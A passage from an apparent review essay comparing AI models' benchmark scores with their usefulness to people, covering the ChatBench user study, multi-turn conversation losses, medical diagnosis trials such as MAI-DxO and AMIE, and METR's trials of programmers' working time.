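| Llama: college maths | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 | 48 |
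| Llama: physics | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 | 73 |
| Llama: moral scenarios | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 | 74 |

Letter-only scores differed from joint accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, and free-text scores differed by 10. So about half of the error came from the test format rather than from users. Anyone who can't afford a study with people could still improve their benchmark a good deal by letting the model write out its answer.

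The remaining errors differed by model and subject. GPT-4o's free-text scores were too high in every subject except moral scenarios. Llama's were about right in mathematics but far too low in moral scenarios, where people were much better than the model. People scored 79% on these questions on their own and 72% to 74% with Llama's help, though a drop that small could be due to chance.

GPT-4o's free-text scores were 25 points higher than Llama's on average. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 in the answer-first condition. Chance may explain a little of the narrowing, since the people who got Llama scored about 3 points higher on their own. Even so, a company might reasonably choose the smaller model if it is cheaper or can run on a phone. The result was more extreme in Merali's trial with professionals, where the choice of model made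 no detectable difference to the quality of their work.

Averages can hide differences on individual questions, so Chang and colleagues also checked whether people with a model did well on the same questions as the model alone. The correlation between the model's free-text accuracy and joint accuracy was 0.45 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.46 in the other. Noise lowers these correlations, because only a few people answered each question with each model. To estimate this effect, the researchers simulated users whose chance of being right on each question equalled the model's own, with as many answers per question as in the real data. These simulations gave correlations of 0.88 to 0.94, so noise explains little of the gap between the observed correlations and 1. Combining the model's accuracy with that of unaided people raised the correlation only to 0.55 or 0.63, depending on the condition.

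### How users lose and gain marks

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the conversations. Only 34% resembled a benchmark test, with the user typing the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer.

To find out why users got answers wrong, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly all 50 times in the free-text test and looked at conversations about them that still ended in a wrong answer. GPT-4o had more than 300 of these. In 36% of them, the model gave the right answer but the user didn't submit it. In 43% it never gave a clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Llama gave the right answer in only 23% of its 116 failed conversations. Both models had answered these questions correctly every time when given the full text, so the most likely reason they did worse in conversation is what users typed. Many users asked a related but different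 question, often leaving out a fact that the model needed.

Chang and colleagues also point out that in 69% of GPT-4o's failures, the user's first message was not a near copy of the question. But the same may have been true of as many as 66% of conversations across the whole study, so the 69% figure is weak evidence without the success rate for such conversations.

Users also sometimes correctly answered questions that the model got right less than 10% of the time by itself. In almost half of these cases, the model had produced the right answer during the conversation, which suggests that the user's wording had helped. In others, the user chose the right option even though the model hadn't. With four options, some of these were surely lucky guesses, but users overruled Llama more often than GPT-4o, as one would expect if they were catching mistakes.

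In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using a chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Whether they also did better than the model alone depended on how many mistakes the model made. With GPT-4o, joint accuracy was below the model's free-text score on 57% of questions and above it on 15%. With Llama, it was below on 39% and above on 44%.

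### Whether people improve on the model

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the answers of 667 ChatBench participants and found that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. This finding depends on how the model is scored. They used ChatBench's letter-only averages across all 396 questions, which are 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone. The free-text averages are about 87% and 64%, and they are the fairer comparison because the chatbots in the experiment could write at any length. People got about 78% right with GPT-4o and 69% to 73% with Llama, so by the free-text averages they did worse than GPT-4o alone and somewhat better than Llama alone.

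The comparison between people with and without a chatbot doesn't have this problem. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16, after allowing for question difficulty and each person's ability. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap.

Riedl and Weidmann also asked whether working well with a chatbot is a separate skill. A statistical model that gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, predicted unseen answers better than a model with a single ability. The two abilities were related (a correlation of 0.64 in the group with the most answers), but at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI was unrelated to ability alone. They then scored people's messages for signs that they were thinking about what information the chatbot had. People with higher scores did better with AI and got better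 replies from it, but they were no better at solving problems alone. The study did not assign people to write this way, so effort or practice with chatbots could explain part of the link. Still, the link fits the finding that omissions lowered marks, and it means that joint accuracy partly depends on which users a study recruits.

### Limits of the experiment

ChatBench's participants answered questions written by others. The ban on copying and pasting was meant to correct for this, since people with their own question usually have to put it into words themselves. The ban makes sense for someone wondering why their boiler keeps cutting out, but a student with a worksheet or an employee with a confusing email can paste the whole text. For them, the free-text score may be a better guide to what the chatbot will reply. People with their own question may also notice more readily when a reply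 doesn't address it, and they rarely have four options to choose from, one of which is certain to be right.

Small payments could have made participants careless. In pilots, the 10-cent bonus raised accuracy by only 3 points, so the results don't seem sensitive to small sums. The pilots don't show how people behave when a job or a tax bill depends on the answer. The bonus also didn't seem to encourage cheating with other tools. In 63 of 66 cases where someone in the bonus pilot switched from a wrong answer to a right one, the new answer matched the one their chatbot had given.

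Both models are now old. Current ones often score close to the maximum on MMLU and similar tests, so users have fewer mistakes to catch. But users can still leave out facts the model needs. GPT-4o already scored 99% on elementary mathematics, and people using it scored only 90% to 92%. A newer model might do better by asking for the missing fact, but ChatBench can't show whether it would.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with somewhat newer models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave people without biological training hard questions and access to several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. These people did far better than those who had only the internet, but the models alone often did better still.

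Some of the difference between a model's published score and its performance in everyday use arises before the user does anything. Developers usually test a model through an API, which lets one program call another, while most people use a website or app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy on nine benchmarks, including MMLU, averaged 3.4 points lower through the chat interface. The comparison is approximate because companies don't reveal exactly which model answers in the app. ChatBench used the same model settings with and without users, so this loss would probably add to the one ChatBench measured.

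### When details arrive one message at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues found that models do badly when a user leaves something out and adds it in a later message. They split instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. They ran more than 200,000 of these conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, such as writing code and summarising documents.

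One of their examples is a GSM8K problem about a boy called Jay making snowballs. The user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages reveal that he makes 20 an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point divides 60 by 20 and gets three hours. Then the user mentions that two melt every 15 minutes. That is eight an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that keeps its first answer, or revises it incorrectly, gets the problem wrong even though the user has now given it all the facts.

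Models' average performance fell from 90% when they received the full instruction to 65% when they received it in pieces. Laban and colleagues also report an average drop of 39%, which is presumably the average of the percentage losses for individual models and tasks. They ran each conversation repeatedly and found that the best attempts got only a little worse, while the gap between the best and worst grew a lot. Models tended to write too much, propose a full solution too early, guess at missing details, and then rely on their earlier wrong answers.

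The simulated user, the language model GPT-4o-mini, was more cooperative than many people. It never changed its instructions, and it always supplied every necessary fact if the conversation went on long enough. Laban and colleagues therefore think losses with real users are probably larger. That is plausible, but real users can also object to a wrong answer, which could make the losses smaller.

The paper won an award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The award committee mentions concerns that the models tested are dated but considers the conclusions still relevant (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, 2026). Later tests support this view. When Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss shrank only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33%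 accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of five models. Scores fell by 13.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 19.3 for GPT-4o and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Grok 4.5 scored highest with full instructions but lost 16.4 points, more than Luna. A buyer therefore can't assume that the model that scores highest on complete questions will lose the fewest points in a conversation.

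Two other studies found that one model's lead over another can shrink or vanish over several turns, much as GPT-4o's did in ChatBench. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. Llama-3.3-70B led a Gemma model by 5.1 points with full questions but was level with it in conversation. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used questions real patients had asked. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and its lead over GPT-4o narrowed from 17.0 to 8.8 points by the third. Follow-up questions may be harder, so the narrowing lead is more informative than the fall in GPT-5's score.

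Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. A model trained to be helpful reasonably guesses what a typical user wants, and the simulated user doesn't correct the guess. They argue that larger models won't solve this, because the conversation lacks the information needed to work out what the user meant. This explains the early messages well, but by the end of a failed conversation in Laban's experiment, the user has revealed everything, and newer models lose somewhat less performance. Their own remedy, a second model that rewrites the conversation as one clear instruction, recovers much of the loss, which suggests that the conversation must have contained much of the needed information.

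Li and colleagues tested whether models are misled by their own earlier replies. They replaced each reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the last message again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change fixed 51% of failures but turned 15% of successes into failures, so the earlier replies contained useful work as well as mistakes. Laban's team recommends that users ask the model to summarise all their requests so far and then start a new chat with that summary, so that the model gets the whole instruction in one message.

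## Medical cases: the model alone, the doctor with the model, and the clinic

The participants in ChatBench were members of the public answering exam questions. Doctors have years of training in the cases they might discuss with a model, so they should be better at telling it what matters and noticing when it makes a mistake. Researchers have compared doctors and models on written cases, on simulated patients and, more recently, in clinics.

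### The 2024 trial with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American doctors in general specialties, about half of them still in training. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. Half, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers also replaced telltale terms such as "livedo reticularis", which points an expert to a few diseases and became a purple, red, lacy rash.

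For each case, doctors filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final diagnosis, and up to three next steps, such as a blood test. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to gave one point for each plausible diagnosis, up to two for the supporting findings, and up to two for the opposing findings. The final diagnosis earned two points if it was the best answer and one if it was plausible or too vague, and the next steps also earned points. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia when the patient has a blood clot in the lung loses points for the final diagnosis, but can still score well by listing the clot as a possibility and ordering the right scan. A score of 76% therefore doesn't mean that a doctor diagnosed 76% of patients correctly.

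The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one.

The researchers also gave the cases directly to GPT-4, three times each, using a prompt they had already refined. Its median score was 92%. They estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, although the interval was wide (2 to 30 points) because there were only six cases. The doctors who had GPT-4 also scored lower than GPT-4 alone.

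### Why the doctors gained so little

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors wrote poor prompts. This is plausible, since 29 of the 50 had never used a chatbot or used one less than once a month. Among doctors who used chatbots more often, those with GPT-4 scored an estimated 5 points higher than those without, while GPT-4 made almost no difference among the others. The interval for the more experienced users ran from −7 to 16, so this is weak evidence that practice helps.

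*Augmentation or erosion?* lists two more of the team's proposed explanations: doctors may have stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial tested none of these explanations, and they call for different remedies. If poor prompts are to blame, a hospital can write good instructions in advance. *From Tool to Teammate* took this approach, using a custom version of GPT-4 built for a randomised trial of joint diagnosis. But if doctors dismiss correct suggestions, even a perfect answer won't help much.

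The benefit may also depend on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about what to do for the patients in five written cases. Those who had GPT-4 scored about 6 points higher than those who didn't. The trial began at almost the same time as Goh's and used the same model, so progress in AI can't explain the better result. A chatbot may help more with treatment plans because a good plan has many parts and the chatbot can remind doctors of the ones they forgot. However, a 6-point benefit is also within Goh's confidence interval, so GPT-4's effect may have been similar in both trials.

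### Scoring the harm that advice could do

A doctor can make the right diagnosis and still give dangerous advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for measuring dangerous advice. Its 100 basic cases come from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. The team changed details to protect patients but kept much of the uncertainty and distraction that textbook cases leave out. Each case has ten variants with changes that should not affect the advice.

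For each case, doctors rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. The model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or less. Errors are more serious the further the rating is from 5, and mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. The main score is F1, the combination of precision and recall used for summaries, with errors weighted this way.

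In a hypothetical case of a simple urinary infection, the experts rate prescribing an antibiotic 9, telling the patient when to come back 8, and ordering a urine test 7. A model recommends the test and the advice but omits the antibiotic. Everything it recommends is appropriate, so its precision is 1. Its weighted recall is (8 + 1)/(24 + 8 + 1), or 0.27, which gives an F1 of 0.43. Without the weights, recall would be 2/3 and F1 would be fairly high, at 0.80, even though the reply leaves the infection untreated.

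Wu and colleagues tested 20 general language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools did best. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions. As a baseline, the researchers scored a reply that recommends nothing. That reply carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, although it would have scored perfectly on a benchmark that counted only wrong statements.

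These percentages probably overstate the danger to real patients. The language model that grades the replies often counts an action as missing if the reply only implies it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the reply might add without prompting. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the figures as rates of harm in real care. The grading still seems sound, since the model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

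A later version of the paper adds a randomised trial from April 2026, in which 101 fully qualified generalists each wrote plans for six of the cases. They wrote two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked, including AI. The doctors' plans scored higher when AI was available, but still lower than those of many AI systems working alone.

In the chat records, doctors who used GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case, and longer chats were not associated with better plans. Doctors often left the model's good suggestions out of their plans, so poor prompting is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some may have rejected the suggestions, while others may have thought them too obvious to write down.

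If the doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4's advice in those chats, so the doctors and the model tended to miss different things. Goh's trial showed that a doctor with a model can do worse than the model alone, but this result suggests that the two could do better together than either does alone if they worked together differently.

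### Simulated patients

In the studies so far, someone had already collected the facts and written them down. Finding those facts is a large part of a doctor's job. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 language models on clinical scenarios. All the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but they did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing possible diagnoses to test.

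Microsoft's MAI-DxO is designed for these earlier steps. It can ask for more information, order tests, and revise its diagnosis as results come in. *Science* published a study of the system on 22 October 2026, and the company announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese column about the study, explains that a single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks up to three tests per round. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth monitors the cost, and a fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

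The column describes a patient who kept falling, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5, working without these roles, focused on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and never found the cause. MAI-DxO established that the patient had had stomach surgery and ate little fruit, and it ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. When the researchers reviewed other cases, they found that ordinary models sometimes stuck to their first idea, as Goh's team had suspected doctors did.

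The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published, and on a second group closer to what an emergency department normally sees. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the accuracy figures:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases | 83% | 36% |
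| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

On the difficult cases, doctors without reference materials got only 22% right, 14 points lower than with them, so the choice of comparison makes a big difference. The doctors were generalists, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), and the study did not include teams of specialists. In a hospital, a generalist with a baffling patient would usually consult a specialist, so the emergency cases are a fairer test. On those, MAI-DxO's lead shrank from 47 points to 33, which is still very large.

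A simulation lets researchers give a system and a doctor the same patient and see which questions each asks and how much the tests would cost, without any risk to a real patient. The study is strong evidence that MAI-DxO is better than a generalist alone at finding the diagnosis in such cases. It is also evidence against the objection that models do well only when they are given all the facts.

But the simulation ends with the diagnosis, so it can't show whether the patient would have received the right treatment or recovered sooner. The cases also come from finished records, in which a clinician has already decided what was worth writing down. A real patient may forget a symptom, describe it badly, or refuse a test. The accuracy figures compare the system with doctors, so a hospital can't learn from them how well its doctors would do with the system's help.

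In another *Science* study, from earlier in 2026, OpenAI's o1-preview read chart data from 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department, among other cases, according to M3 Global Research. It outperformed the doctors. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) concludes that such models may be especially useful early in care, when information is limited. This seems to conflict with Mass General Brigham's finding that models do worst at the early steps, though different models and scoring may explain some of the disagreement. Even in this study, people had examined the patients and written the notes before the model saw them.

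### Getting clinicians to use the advice

In a clinic, it also matters when the advice arrives and whether anyone reads it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, which runs 24-hour medical centres in Nairobi, learned this over several years. Its first tool gave reminders based on decision trees for some common conditions, but fixed rules couldn't cover the variety of patients its clinicians saw. Penda then tried an early assistant built on a language model and noticed some improvements in care.

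Penda still had to get the assistant's timing right. An assistant that interrupts too often causes alert fatigue, where staff stop paying attention to warnings, while one that rarely interrupts may miss the moment when a clinician is choosing a drug. Penda wanted the next version, AI Consult, to step in at key decisions, and it worked closely with clinicians to get them to use it.

Unlike the chatbots in Goh's and Wu's trials, AI Consult gives advice without being asked. Some doctors in Wu's trial never asked the chatbot for help. A tool that offers advice unasked might help those doctors, but researchers would have to test it during real appointments, because doctors are unlikely to develop alert fatigue while working through six cases in an hour for a study.

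### Google's clinic study

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a chatbot from Google, with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent appointment first had a typed conversation with AMIE, which asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. A doctor watched each conversation live. The patient's own clinician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. The analysis covers the 98 patients who completed both the conversation and the appointment.

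The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. This is encouraging, but 98 conversations are too few to rule out a rare danger. Even if 3% of conversations needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 98 (0.97⁹⁸). The supervisors did sometimes step in with a comment. Brodeur and colleagues report three such cases, including one where AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' later account, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats.

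Eight weeks later, three doctors reviewed each patient's records to establish the final diagnosis. It was AMIE's first choice for 56% of patients, among its top three for 75%, and somewhere on its list for 90%. These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the final diagnosis was often the clinician's judgement. The clinician had been sent AMIE's list beforehand, and if it influenced that judgement, the researchers were partly marking AMIE against its own suggestions.

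The same problem affects the comparison between AMIE and the clinicians. Other doctors rated both sets of diagnoses and plans without knowing where they came from, and found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in whether the plans were appropriate and safe. But many of the clinicians had read AMIE's transcript, so this didn't compare AMIE with unaided clinicians. The raters did find the clinicians' plans clearly more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had not seen AMIE's plans, so they could not simply copy and improve them.

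Clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits, according to Live Well News. In surveys for another 16 visits, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read it. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the conversations led to better appointments. Patients might have prepared just as well by filling in a form. A future trial could test this by randomly assigning patients to AMIE or a form.

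The study also shows how hard it is to include the people a tool is meant for. Participants had to use a computer rather than a phone and have English as their main language. They tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60. Two people dropped out during the chat because the study's rules excluded what they wanted to discuss, which was a pregnancy-related matter for one and a mental health problem for the other. The clinic's records gave a different reason for their visits, so a benchmark that started from the recorded reason would have tested the model on the wrong problem.

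### Should the model replace the doctor?

If GPT-4 scores 92% alone and 76% with a doctor, it may seem best to leave the doctor out. Wu's trial makes this argument harder to dismiss, because many newer systems also beat doctors with AI help. A hospital can't assume that a doctor's oversight will improve a model's advice.

Goh and colleagues warn against drawing this conclusion from their trial. Clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in each case, so GPT-4 did not work entirely alone. This was a good objection in 2024, but it is weaker now that MAI-DxO chooses its own questions and tests and AMIE takes a history from real patients. Someone still has to examine the patient, but that person need not make the diagnosis.

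A common reason to keep a doctor involved is to catch the model's mistakes. That works best for errors visible in the reply, such as a drug the patient is allergic to. Most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, and a plan with something missing can look complete. A doctor would probably be more likely to notice the gap if they wrote their own plan before reading the model's. Wu's calculation for combined plans supports this idea, but the experts rated only medical harm. Needless tests could still lower the score, but their price didn't count. In a clinic, following every suggestion from both the doctor and the model could be expensive, and cost was one of the areas where AMIE's plans fell short.

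A second model might also fill the gaps. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models could outperform the best single one, provided a strong model did the final review. Mixing models from different companies worked better than having one model review itself. Anyone who wants to keep the doctor as a reviewer should therefore show that the doctor catches problems another model would miss. For example, the doctor might know that a particular patient can't afford a treatment or won't agree to it, which would fit the higher marks for practicality in Google's study.

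The case for letting a model act alone is strongest where patients would otherwise get no advice. Every model that Wu and colleagues tested carried less risk of severe harm than doing nothing, and many people wait a long time to see a specialist. For a patient who can see a doctor today, the relevant comparison is with that doctor, with or without AI. Making that comparison would require a trial that randomly assigns patients to a doctor, a model or both and tracks their health, including any harm from missed diagnoses and unnecessary treatment.

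## Programmers' working time: METR's trials from 2025 to 2026

Trials that measure working time can finish in months, whereas those that track patients' health can take years. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has run trials of programmers' working time. In the first, AI made experienced developers slower. By early 2026, METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up, but it was struggling to find developers who would work without AI for comparison.

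### The first trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models at the time.

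One task was to fix a function that splits text into sentences. The function wrongly treated each extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI, or 45 minutes with it. The developer was assigned by coin flip to work without AI and finished in 24 minutes.

Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or proposed changes. These can go up without more getting done, because AI may write the same function at greater length. METR instead fixed the list of tasks before the coin flip and measured the change in time:

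S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A positive S means that tasks took longer when developers could use AI. Over 246 tasks averaging about two hours each, S was +19%. The confidence interval runs from +2% to +39% (METR, 2026). The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

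Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%, although they had logged the time for every task themselves. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times. The 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economists whom METR consulted also misjudged the effect, predicting savings of 38% and 39% respectively.

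### Why good benchmark scores didn't save time

Coding benchmarks had given these experts some reason for optimism. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, and automated tests check whether a model's code solves each one. In early 2025, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of them without help, according to *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026).

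A simple calculation shows how a model could do that well and still slow people down. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand. Trying AI costs c minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. With probability p the result is good enough to use, and otherwise the developer does the task by hand after all. Then:

expected time with AI = c + (1 − p)T

AI saves time only if the time spent on prompting and checking (c) is less than the model's chance of success (p) multiplied by the time the task takes by hand (T). For a one-hour task and a model that succeeds half the time, c must be less than 30 minutes. If c is 40 minutes, the task takes 70 minutes on average, 17% longer than working by hand. This calculation simplifies real work, where a developer can give up early or keep half of what the model wrote. But even a perfect benchmark of unaided success would measure only p, and the time saved also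 depends on c and T.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, using interviews, surveys and screen recordings. They found evidence for five, which fit this calculation fairly well:

- The projects were large and complex, and developers said AI coped badly with that.
- AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project did things.
- Its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.
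- The developers knew their projects so well that they were already fast without help.
- They expected too much of AI. They were always free to ignore it, but recordings of the tasks where METR allowed AI show them using it about 84% of the time.

METR also labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of recordings, though it discarded some of these because of technical faults and other problems. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They were also idle a little more often.

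Neither a change of editor nor forbidden AI use explains the slowdown. Most developers worked in a similar editor with and without AI, and they were slowed down too. METR found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. Inexperience with Cursor is harder to rule out, because only 44% of the developers had used it before. But those developers slowed down by about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

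Sixteen developers are too few to settle which of 21 causes mattered, and Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative. They also warn against applying the result to other settings. Someone starting a small project, or working on unfamiliar code, might have saved a lot of time with the same tools. They add that developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to take part, which could have biased the result, but they had no clear evidence of this.

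### Code that passes the tests but not the review

On an open-source project, the maintainers decide which changes go into the code. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and that the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell them which changes the models had written.

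The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, even though every one had already been accepted once. METR therefore rescaled the scores so that 68% counted as 100%. If maintainers would accept a model's changes for 34% of the problems, the model scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

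Sometimes the code didn't fix the problem, or it broke something else. Often it worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the study's 95 problems and its successor, Claude 4 Opus, passed on 60, but because of such flaws the share that maintainers would accept barely rose. Most of the gain was in code that passed the tests but still wasn't good enough to accept.

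Rejected code wasn't necessarily useless. The maintainers judged about 85% of the human changes to be at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so many of their objections to those changes must have been small. But when METR counted any change more than 80% of the way to acceptable as a success, the models still did much worse than on the tests, so small objections alone can't explain the gap between the maintainers' judgments and the test results.

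The comparison also disadvantages the models because each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the code. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. However, it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because maintainers would usually insist on tests.

The benchmark can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. To check for this, METR had maintainers review the 31 changes that had failed the tests. These covered 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a good solution to only one.

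In the calculation above, a model that passes the tests half the time but satisfies maintainers only a quarter of the time has a p of 0.25. A developer with a one-hour task saves time only if prompting and checking take less than 15 minutes, instead of 30. METR says the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements makes the slowdown in its first trial "slightly less surprising". But the newest model the maintainers assessed dates from 2025, so current models may well do better.

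### Feeling faster

People other than programmers also overestimate the time that AI saves. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three studies with 2,691 people in total. The studies used 24 small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medallists. In the second study, one group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot. A separate group did the tasks, with some people randomly assigned to a condition where they had to use the chatbot. The table gives average times in seconds.

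| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| Actual | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |

People predicted the time without AI quite accurately, but tasks with AI took twice as long as they expected. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than they had expected the whole task to take. AI saved 7.5 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

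On the easier tasks, people took 60 seconds alone and 70 with the chatbot. In terms of the earlier calculation, c was greater than T, so the chatbot would have wasted time even if every answer had been perfect. A related paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), reports no difference on easy tasks and a saving of about 26 seconds on harder ones.

People may be mistaking ease for speed. In Yu's second study, those who used the chatbot rated their mental effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for those who worked alone. Some of METR's developers also said that work with AI took less effort. If AI does make work easier, people might reasonably prefer it even when it saves no time. But this explanation is far from certain, because in Yu's first study, where people chose whether to use the chatbot, those who used it reported slightly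 more effort.

Practice didn't correct the error, at least within a session. In the third study, Yu and colleagues had some people use the chatbot for two tasks while others worked alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it. Those who had already used the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of the remaining easy tasks, compared with 27.7% in the other group, and were more convinced that it was quicker.

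All of these tasks take less than five minutes, so the size of the error may not carry over to a day's programming. The mistake by METR's developers is also more striking, because they misjudged work they had just finished, while the people predicting here had not done the tasks.

### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten developers from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on 143 projects, some of them smaller and younger than those in the first trial, and submitted more than 800 tasks. A random draw again decided whether they could use AI for each task. METR published these results in early 2026:

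| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, from February 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

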